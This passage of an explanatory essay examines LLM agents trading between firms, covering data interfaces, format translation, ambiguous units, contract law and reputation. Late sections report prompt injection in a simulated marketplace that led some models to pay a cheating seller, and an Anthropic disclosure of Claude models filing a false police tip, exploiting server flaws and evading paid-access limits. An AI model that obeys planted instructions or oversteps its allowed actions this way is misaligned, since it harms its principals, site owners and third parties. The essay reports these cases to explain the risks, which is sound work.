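| Ordinary pages | 0.67 | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| Search index | 0.77 | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 seconds |
| MCP | 0.75 | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 seconds |

MCP and NLWeb differ mainly in whether the shops share a vocabulary. Sharing one raised the score by only 0.01 but halved the text that the models had to process. The search index scored highest using only the plain text of the pages, although its agents used ready-made functions for the checkout. These results are good evidence for Petrova and colleagues' view, because the models coped with four shops' different field names and a common vocabulary mostly saved money.

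The results depended much more on how clearly the task described the product than on the route. When the task named an exact product, GPT-5 scored 0.96 through the index, MCP and NLWeb. For vague requests, such as one for a compact keyboard for working away from home, the average across the four models was between 0.59 and 0.66 on every route. The wholesaler's order is in the easier group because it gives a part number, but even there GPT-5 made mistakes that an ordinary lookup by part number would not.

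A later experiment seems to point the other way. In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) built two versions of a shop with the same products, prices and stock. The second version added product data in JSON and JSON-LD, clearer button labels, and dates and evidence for its claims. Over 300 runs with three models, agents fully completed 49.3% of the tasks in the first version and 89.3% in the second.

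Part of this gap comes from incomplete answers, and the figures are 78% and 91.3% if partial successes count. The plain version also kept its product data inside JavaScript code, where an agent could easily miss some of it. Because the improved version changed several things at once, the experiment supports putting information where a program can find it, but is weaker evidence that shops must share a vocabulary. Results also varied by model, with GPT-4.1 fully completing 32% of the tasks in the plain shop and Grok 4 Fast 64%.

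Both teams used models from 2025, so current agents should do better on ordinary pages. Neither team tested an agent that works directly with RDF, as the Semantic Web's designers intended. In *Intelligent Agents*, an October 2025 workshop paper, Charpenay asks whether such an agent could be more accurate or cheaper than a chatbot, but reviews existing work instead of running an experiment. Charpenay finds that the sources for at least 40% of the questions in SimpleQA, a popular test, are also available in RDF, but that the agents taking the test don't use the RDF versions. The Mannheim figures suggest that structured data would at least be cheaper to read.

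No interface can supply a fact that the seller leaves out. *Get In, Decide, Prove* used fixed rules and an automated visitor that identified itself to assess 330 merchants with online stores. The visitor could determine the full price of a purchase at only 18 of them.

### Translating one firm's format into another's

EDI suppliers pay programmers to write a translation map for each hub, so firms could save the most by having a model that understands formats do this work. Early results were modest. Parciak, Vandevoort and colleagues (2024), in *Schema Matching with Large Language Models*, asked models to match the columns of health databases using only their names and descriptions. The models did worse when the prompt contained too little or too much context.

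Falcão, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLM-based interoperability*, had 13 open models convert data between two systems, either by converting each record directly or by writing a program to do it. When the task included a unit conversion, every model failed at converting the records directly. The best result came from qwen2.5-coder, which wrote a correct program in 75% of attempts.

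Newer commercial models still had this weakness in March 2026. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *SAGAI-MID*, gave six models, including GPT-5.2, ten conversion tasks. One task started with a weather record like this:

```
{"city": "Amsterdam", "temperature_celsius": 18.5}
```

The receiving system expected the city inside a "location" field and the temperature in Fahrenheit, so the right answer contained 65.3. The models almost always matched the fields correctly, with a score of at least 0.98, but they had trouble with the values. In a similar task with temperature sensors, they produced an exactly correct record in only about half of the attempts. GPT-5 failed that task every time, while the older GPT-4o solved it every time when it converted the data directly. These figures are rough because there were only ten tasks and three runs of each combination, but using an expensive model clearly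 did not guarantee a correct record.

Bosch, a large supplier of car parts, has tried the same thing on vehicle data. In *Constraint-Guided Enterprise Data Mapping with Large Language Models*, Monka, Anantharam and colleagues (2026) give the example of a Fiat Panda whose engine is 1000 cc in one catalogue and 1.0 litre in another. They built a deliberately hard test of 120 records and about 12,000 possible matches, in which the most similar-looking match was usually wrong. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, got 10% of the records completely right when choosing among candidates found by a text search.

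Monka and colleagues then added fixed rules that removed every candidate with the wrong unit, number or identifier before the model chose. Together with instructions on which fields to compare and how to convert them, the rules raised the figure to 52.5% and cut wrong answers from 69.2% to 26.7%. Without the rules, the larger GPT-5.4 still mostly picked matches that broke them. They also found that a model asked to write the rules reliably chose the right fields but often got the conversion between them wrong, much as Larsen and Moghaddam's models did.

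*Surprising Effectiveness of Self-Demonstrations in Enhancing Schema-Ontology Mapping with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for matching company databases to ontologies. Models did badly when given the task directly, and much better when the researchers split it into steps and used rules to narrow the choices.

*LLM-Driven Approach to Modeling Tool Interoperability in Automotive Domain* (2026) reports a more favourable result from the car industry. Two models small enough to run on a firm's own computers transferred every element of a design from one engineering notation to another, and their only errors were in the syntax of the output. That task is closer to rewriting an X12 order in EDIFACT than to working out what a set contains.

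The experiments suggest that models have nearly solved finding the matching field, but not converting its value. This is a reason to have the model write a conversion program once. A person can test the program on a few old orders, and it then treats every order alike. Larsen and Moghaddam's system took 10 to 104 seconds to handle a new pair of formats, and less than a thousandth of a second once it had stored the program.

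EDI companies already sell something similar. TrueCommerce uses an AI to read a hub's guide and draft the map, and says this makes mapping 50% faster and assigns 94% of the map's elements correctly. Its experts still review every map before it goes live. These are the vendor's figures, but it is plausible that the supplier pays less for writing maps while still paying for checking them.

Small firms without EDI send PDFs or paper, so the model has to read the numbers first. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports that one extraction tool got 94% of invoice fields right, but 91% in the lines that list the goods and their quantities. *OCR or Not?* (2026) includes a delivery note for 13 items that a model recorded as 7, apparently because the item number was next to the quantity.

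### 500 pads or 500 sets

Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing clerk types "500 brake pads" and means 500 sets of four, or 2,000 pads. A manufacturer could also take it to mean 500 single pads, or 125 sets. In X12 the order line carries a unit code, so the two readings look different:

```
PO1*1*500*ST*12.40**VP*BPX-118~
PO1*1*500*EA*3.10**VP*BPX-118~
```

With the codes ST for sets and EA for single pads, the manufacturer's program never has to interpret the word "pads". It still relies on the clerk's software to have entered the right code.

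An LLM agent that receives only the clerk's words has to infer the unit from other clues. Manufacturers normally sell pads by the axle set, and a limit of 12.40 dollars suits a set that costs 11.90. The model would probably choose sets, and would usually be right. But when the unit code is missing, an EDI program can reject the order, whereas a model can guess the unit and carry on.

It could also ask. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, compared guessing with asking, and the current version of their paper uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller model Gemma. In one test, 57 requests for flights left the choice of airline open:

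| What the agent did | Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct | Gemma correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed | 0% | 16% |
| Could ask a question in ordinary language | 67% | 75% |
| Checked each required field and asked about the gaps | 72% | 88% |

In a second test, on ambiguous general questions, Claude could also ask for clarification but rarely did. It got 44% right, compared with 35% when it guessed and 52% when the procedure forced it to check for ambiguity. The program that answered the agents' questions was always correct, but a busy clerk would make mistakes, so the real benefit of asking is probably smaller.

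Fleming and colleagues then removed the list of possible answers from the fixed check. The flight results stayed the same, because noticing that a request names no airline takes no special knowledge. Accuracy on the general questions fell from 51% to 35%, because those required the model to know which meanings were possible. With brake pads, a model can notice a missing unit without knowing the trade, but it needs to know the trade to suspect that "set" might mean the eight pads for a whole car.

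Rare mistakes matter because firms place so many orders. If the wholesaler places 10,000 orders a month and its agent misreads one in a thousand, ten orders a month will be wrong. Suppose that each time the wholesaler wanted 500 single pads and received 500 sets, leaving it with 375 sets too many, worth 4,462.50 dollars at 11.90 each. Suppose also that the agent saves five dollars of clerical work per order, or 50,000 dollars a month.

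| What happens to the surplus pads | Monthly cost of ten mistakes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer takes them back, and each return costs 200 dollars in freight and labour | $2,000 |
| The manufacturer refuses, and the wholesaler cannot sell them | $44,625 |

The firm can ignore the problem in the first case, but in the second, one mistake in a thousand uses up almost 90% of the saving. If the agent asked a clerk about one order in twenty, at five minutes a question and 40 dollars an hour, the questions would cost about 1,700 dollars a month. Asking is therefore well worth it when the seller will not take the goods back, and barely worth it when the seller will.

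The ten mistakes would also not be spread evenly, because an agent that misunderstands one manufacturer's catalogue may get every order to that manufacturer wrong. This makes the error more expensive but easier to spot, because a simple program could hold any order four times larger than the last one for the same part.

### Constraints that nobody states

Wooldridge and colleagues argued that earlier agents failed partly because it is difficult to state preferences in full. Language models help a good deal, because a person can now write "nothing with a nine-hour stopover" without learning a formal notation, but they still have to think of each preference themselves.

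*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) tested language models with simulated shoppers who want one particular film, book or item of clothing, but at first know only a few of the features that matter to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the shopper to the right item 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, and 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them over five turns of conversation. None of the five models tested passed 56% in the conversations in any of the three product areas.

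Asking more questions did not solve the problem, because shoppers cannot answer questions about features they have never considered. In a study of 25 real people choosing a sweater, every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. After seeing examples, they could state a preference in 85% of cases. *AcCoRD* (2026), another test of how agents work with users, also includes preferences that an agent cannot learn by asking directly and can bring out only by first showing the user something relevant.

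The wholesaler avoids most of this when it reorders a part it already knows, but problems start when it buys from a new supplier. Suppose the clerk has never mentioned noise because the usual pads are quiet. The agent finds another make for $11.40 that meets every limit it was given, but the wholesaler's taxi customers return the pads because they squeal. Asking the clerk about other requirements would not have helped, because the clerk would have said there were none. A useful agent would have explained that the cheaper pads use a harder material, which lasts longer but makes more noise, and let the clerk decide.

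### A standard envelope with ambiguous contents

Several researchers doubt that the new protocols have done much about meaning. Fleming and colleagues point out that A2A and MCP standardise the envelope of a message but not its contents. A request to book a flight to "New York" can be valid without identifying the airport. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, found mature support for transport and message formats, but little for asking what a message meant or checking that both sides understood it the same way. Developers handle this in prompts and extra code instead. A prompt that tells an agent how one supplier counts pads does the same job as a hub's implementation guide, and is just as private. *Agent-OSI* (2026) acknowledges that its proposed architecture standardises only syntax, and leaves the problem of shared meaning to future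 research.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents have to work out meanings as they talk, because no protocol could cover every situation and nobody could force other people's agents to use it. This went badly in the paper's own experiment, which gave two copies of the same model half of a maze each and had them agree on a route, with no rules about how to communicate. Almost all of the 32 models did worse in pairs than alone.

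In one pair, the first agent gave positions as row and column, while the second read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the mistake did not show in the first messages. OpenAI's o3, one of the stronger models, began by defining its notation and its starting point. Doing so takes one sentence and is also good practice for an agent ordering brake pads.

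Supporters of the protocols have three replies. One is that the seller can publish a schema and reject any order that does not fit it. For the brake pads, the schema could require these fields:

```
"quantity":      {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
"unit":          {"enum": ["EA", "ST"]},
"pads_per_unit": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}
```

An order without a unit would now fail validation, so the agent would have to choose one or ask. If it chose the wrong unit, the order would still pass. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) warns that a well-formed error like this travels further into a company than a crash would. The list of permitted units is also an agreed vocabulary, in this case an old one from EDI. It is far smaller than an ontology of car parts, but somebody has to foresee each field, and a manufacturer would be unlikely to add one for noise before the first complaints.

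Another reply is that the seller can confirm the order before shipping, as EDI suppliers do. This works if the confirmation restates the order in different terms. "500 brake pads confirmed" would repeat the ambiguity, but "500 sets of 4, 2,000 pads in total, 5,950 dollars" gives the buyer's software a number to compare with its stock records. The comparison needs no language model and would catch an error that two agents running the same model might both miss.

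The third reply is to use signatures. If a manufacturer signs the description of its ordering tool, including the sentence "one set is four pads", it cannot quietly change the sentence after a dispute begins. But *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) notes that AP2 and ACP protect the record of who authorised what, but do not establish whether the delivered product matches its description. It also cites a security study in which hidden instructions misled an agent before it signed, so the signature was valid but the purchase was wrong. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) raises the corresponding problem for sellers of how a shop's own systems should enforce the commercial meaning of the answers it gives to agents.

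## Authority, liability and honest dealing between strangers

A valid signature on a mistaken order doesn't settle whether the buyer has to pay. Suppose a clerk at a car-parts wholesaler asks for 500 sets of brake pads, but the firm's software agent orders 5,000 from a manufacturer that has never dealt with the wholesaler before. At $11.90 a set, the bill is $59,500 instead of $5,950.

The manufacturer needs to know whether the wholesaler authorised the order, and both firms need to know who pays for the error. Each also depends on the other's honesty. The manufacturer may have worded its catalogue to cause the mistake, or the wholesaler may be inventing one because it has found cheaper pads. Trading partners settle most of this in their agreement, but strangers have only the general law, whatever they can check about each other, and any help from the company that handles the payment.

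### Contracts that no person has read

American law has long accepted that two machines can make a contract. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 of the act, which Massachusetts enacted as *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms.

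The drafters had EDI in mind. In one of their examples, a car maker's computer sends an order to a supplier's computer, which confirms it and processes the shipment. They reasoned that the intention a contract needs comes from the people who program and use the machine. They treated a program as a tool, and the user of a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and expected courts to adapt.

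The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) wrote a similar rule for trade between firms in different countries. Under article 12 of its *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007), a contract between two automated systems is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The UN adopted the text in 2005, and it has been in force since 2013.

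Another article treats a price on a public website as an invitation to make offers, unless the seller clearly intends it to be binding. The wholesaler's order would then be an offer that the manufacturer could still refuse. The article doesn't cover a quote that the manufacturer's agent sends only to the wholesaler, so that quote may bind the manufacturer as soon as the wholesaler's agent accepts.

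UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), explicitly covers AI systems but has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes each action of an automated system to a person or firm, using any procedure the two sides have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome surprised them. Under this rule, the wholesaler could not escape the order for 5,000 sets by arguing that its agent, and not the firm, had placed it.

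Under American agency law, a human clerk can bind a firm if the firm's own conduct made the clerk appear to have authority. A manufacturer that has dealt with the firm for years has seen plenty of such conduct, but a stranger has seen only the order.

### Who pays for a mistake

The legal texts are kinder to people who make mistakes than to machines:

| Text | A clerk mistypes an order on the seller's automated page | The buyer's own program makes the mistake |
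|---|---|---|
| UETA (1999) | The clerk can cancel if the page gave no chance to correct the error | The general law of mistake applies, unless the firms had agreed on a way to detect errors |
| UN convention (2005) | The clerk or the employer can withdraw the mistaken part, on the same condition | Other law applies |
| UNCITRAL model law (2024) | Not covered | An optional article may stop the seller from relying on the order |

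The clerk must also report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the goods. These rules give sellers a reason to show a confirmation page, but they don't protect a firm that leaves its ordering to a program.

The optional article is article 8 of the model law. It prevents the manufacturer from relying on the order for 5,000 sets if two conditions hold:

1. The wholesaler could not reasonably have expected its agent to place such an order.
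2. The manufacturer knew, or should have known, that the wholesaler did not expect it.

If the wholesaler had bought 500 sets every month for years, the manufacturer should have questioned an order for 5,000. A new customer has no order history to make such a mistake stand out, so article 8 protects strangers least. The manufacturer can also exclude the article in its terms of sale, which the wholesaler's agent may accept without telling anyone.

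The first condition is also a problem for LLM agents. Their users know that they sometimes misread things, so a manufacturer could argue that the wholesaler should have expected an occasional wrong quantity. According to UNCITRAL's guide, article 8 mainly addresses systems that are distinguished by their unpredictability. If a court accepted the manufacturer's argument, the article would give little protection to the users of those systems.

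If the manufacturer's agent mistakenly quotes 1.19 dollars a set instead of 11.90, a purchasing clerk with four other quotes near 12 dollars would realise that something was wrong, so the wholesaler could not insist on the price. But if only the wholesaler's agent saw the quotes, it is unclear whether the wholesaler "should have known". UNCITRAL considered a rule for deciding what a firm knows or intends when a program acts for it, perhaps based on how the firm had designed and deployed the program, but left the matter to judges.

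Some closed markets avoid these arguments because their rules specify which erroneous trades the operator will reverse. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, reversed trades in six stocks after Knight Capital's software fault. Two firms that meet on the open web have no such operator.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

One early ruling concerned a chatbot's statement. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt flew at full price and applied, but the airline refused.

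In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and that customers need not check one part of a site against another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

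The decision fits the idea that a program is its user's tool, but it is a modest precedent because it comes from a small-claims body and concerns misleading advice to a consumer, not a contract between machines. Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT. The reasoning on reliance may not apply to the wholesaler. A grieving customer can reasonably miss a contradiction between two pages, but a court might expect more of an agent that can read a manufacturer's whole website in seconds.

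In August 2026, the appeals judges in Amazon's case against Perplexity treated an AI assistant as a tool and its user as the person acting. The ruling was about access to a website, so it did not settle who pays for a bad purchase.

### Chains of delegation

Treating an agent as its user's tool works best when there is one agent and one user. Suppose a wholesaler subscribes to a purchasing service, whose agent runs on another company's model and hands the delivery to a freight company's agent. The freight agent books air freight for 3,000 dollars when a truck would have cost 180. UNCITRAL's guide lists several factors that can help identify who used the system, including who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Here the wholesaler benefits from the delivery, the purchasing service controls the settings and the freight company deployed the agent that made the booking,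 so the factors point to three different firms.

The model law also does not cover the relationship between a user and the company that supplies the system. The wholesaler might have to pay for the air freight and then try to recover the money under its subscription contract, which may well limit the service's liability to a few months' fees.

European lawmakers had not settled these questions either. In August 2025 the European Commission was considering whether to build on the UN model law or to rely on recommendations and voluntary contract terms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*. A study to guide the choice was due in 2026.

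The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for legislators, adopted model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. For business, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard clauses that firms could adopt, though the institute had not yet approved the 28 May draft. Even approved clauses would apply only if both firms accepted them, so two strangers' agents would need a way to propose and accept them. Open-edi's designers similarly wanted firms to share scripts for their deals.

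### Magentic Marketplace

Even with clear law, the wholesaler would prefer an agent that does not choose badly. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Microsoft, built a simulated market to test how well agents choose. In the larger version, 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 represented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a restaurant with live music that serves a certain dish. The customer's agent searched a directory, questioned the businesses' agents, received priced offers and paid for one.

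The experiment scored each purchase with a simple formula:

```
utility = value × fit − price
```

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of the goods, so if 500 sets of brake pads cost 6,200 dollars on average, their value is 12,400. Buying the right pads for 5,950 dollars scores 12,400 minus 5,950, or 6,450, while buying pads that do not fit for the same price scores minus 5,950. Paying 50 cents too much per set lowers the score by only 250 points, so an agent should prioritize fit far above saving the last few cents.

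With an ordinary search function, the commercial models beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business that had the right items. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. These agents could not use the wider choice that is supposed to be one of the main benefits of open automated commerce.

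The agents were also hasty. In 60 to 100% of cases they chose the first offer to arrive, and they rarely chose the third. The lowest rate came from GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor, which took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A business could therefore gain more by replying faster than by offering a better price. If the wholesaler's agent accepted the first of three bids, at 12.30 dollars, without considering a later one at 11.90, the wholesaler would overpay by 200 dollars.

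Kasbah's users complained of the same haste in 1996. Bansal and colleagues suspect that language models have a deeper problem with decisions that unfold over time, but another test in the same paper suggests a simple remedy. When three identical businesses appeared together in a list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked each about equally often. An ordinary program could therefore hold all offers until a deadline, as FIPA's contract net did, and then show them to the model together. This would not help every model, since the small Qwen3-4B picked the third business 57.1% of the time among restaurants and 66.7% among contractors.

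The researchers also let some businesses cheat by inventing awards or customer reviews, spreading false alarms about competitors, or putting text in their descriptions that posed as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though Gemini had some trouble with the strongest fake instructions. Such instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business.

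These results come from 2025 models in an invented market, where businesses could not earn a reputation and agents did not learn from earlier purchases. Newer models probably resist crude tricks better, but cheaters can improve too. Differences between models are the more lasting concern, because a seller can try its tricks on every visiting agent and needs only a few to fall for them.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

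Bansal and colleagues measured how well agents chose, but not how much a stronger model could gain by haggling with a weaker one. For example, suppose the manufacturer would sell a set for as little as 10.90 dollars and the wholesaler would pay as much as 12.40. On 500 sets, they have 750 dollars to divide. If the manufacturer has the better negotiator and gets 12.20 a set, it gains 650 dollars and the wholesaler 100.

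Researchers on earlier software agents anticipated this problem. Wooldridge and colleagues recall that they designed negotiation protocols in which an agent with more memory or a faster processor would gain no advantage. Some came with mathematical proofs that the outcome would be fair if both agents acted rationally. An agent could publish its program code because the other side could not exploit it.

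A fixed rule helps. If both agents state their true limits and the price is set halfway between them, the pads cost 11.65 dollars and each firm gains 375 dollars, whatever computers they use. But this rule rewards lying. If the wholesaler gave its limit as 11.40 dollars, the price would drop to 11.15 and it would save another 250 dollars. If it gave 10.80, there would be no deal. The designers of better protocols tried to remove such rewards, which is possible only under particular assumptions about what each side wants and knows.

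LLM agents usually bargain in free conversation, for which nobody has proved a comparable result. Publishing an agent's instructions would also be unwise, because they often include the most the principal will pay. For a standard part such as brake pads, the wholesaler can avoid bargaining by asking several manufacturers for one final price each.

### A form that nobody had forbidden

Agents can also go beyond what their principals wanted even when the other side applies no pressure. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. The actions occurred both in tests and in the company's internal use, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

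Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces part of Anthropic's account of a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model used the police department's form to report that it had seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. Police software marked the tip as spam, and the police didn't learn what had happened for about two months.

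The model had broken none of the listed rules, because Anthropic had not thought to forbid filling in forms. A wholesaler could make the same omission if it told its agent to collect prices but place no orders. The agent might then fill in a form that reserves stock and carries a cancellation fee. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also blocks actions the firm did not foresee. Software outside the model has to enforce the list, since a model can misread its instructions.

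Other incidents in the disclosure matter more to sellers. Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data that its owners offered only for a fee. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. A manufacturer that charges a cent for its stock list could lose that cent to an agent whose principal never intended to cheat.

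A list of incidents does not show how often such things happen, and the instruction to invent tasks on random pages was more likely to cause odd behaviour than a purchase order would be. Still, Anthropic, which knows its models better than any wholesaler could, switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

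### Remedies and their gaps

Several remedies already exist for card payments and for the new protocols, and each covers only some of these problems:

| Remedy | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | An order beyond the price, quantity or date that the principal signed for | Pads that meet every stated limit but squeal |
| Spending limit | A fault that repeats the same order thousands of times | One wrong order below the limit, or several agents of one firm that each stay within their own limit |
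| Chargeback, in which a bank reverses a card payment | Payment for goods that never arrive | Bank transfers and stablecoin payments, and a buyer who keeps the pads and disputes the charge anyway |
| Registered agent identity | An impostor who orders in the wholesaler's name | A registered firm that cheats |

Hidden instructions can still steer an agent within the limits of its mandate, and the mandate can weaken a chargeback. The usual grounds for a chargeback are that the cardholder did not authorise the payment, or that the goods did not arrive or were not as described. If the agent orders the wrong part within the mandate's limits, the manufacturer can produce the signed mandate and show that it shipped exactly what the agent ordered.

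Reputation does not reliably fill these gaps. Singh wanted agent messages to create public commitments, and a record of kept and broken commitments would show strangers whom to trust. But a dishonest seller can abandon a bad record and start a new agent under a new name, so the record deters cheating only if buyers treat newcomers worse than established sellers.

Buyers can respond by trusting newcomers with less. Suppose they pay in advance, order only 20 sets at a time from a new seller and 500 from an established one, and the seller earns 1.50 dollars a set. An established seller that takes 5,950 dollars and ships nothing gains 5,200 dollars more than the 750 it would have earned honestly. It must then start again, earning 30 dollars an order instead of 750 until it has a new record:

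| Small orders before buyers trust a new seller | Profit lost while starting again | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3,600 | Yes |
| 8 | $5,760 | No |

This also delays honest newcomers, who have to complete the same eight small orders. The calculation assumes that those orders are real, but a cheat with a hundred selling agents could have its own buying agents place them, and so build a hundred good records for almost nothing.

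A reputation is harder to discard if it belongs to the principal instead of the agent, and the principal has had to prove its identity to a bank or card network. Open commerce then depends on admission rules again, though looser ones than a stock exchange's. Even an honest firm's record has a weakness peculiar to LLM agents, because replacing the underlying model may change the agent's behaviour overnight without changing its name or record.

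Insurance could cover the remaining losses if they are independent. Suppose 1,000 wholesalers each have a 1% chance per year of losing a 6,200-dollar order to an agent's mistake. An insurer would expect about ten claims a year, or 62,000 dollars, and could cover them by charging each firm a little over 62 dollars a year. But if all 1,000 firms use the same model and a faulty update makes every agent misread the same catalogue, the claims come to 6.2 million dollars at once. If that happened once every 100 years on average, the average yearly cost would be the same, but the insurer would need 100 years of premiums available from the first day.
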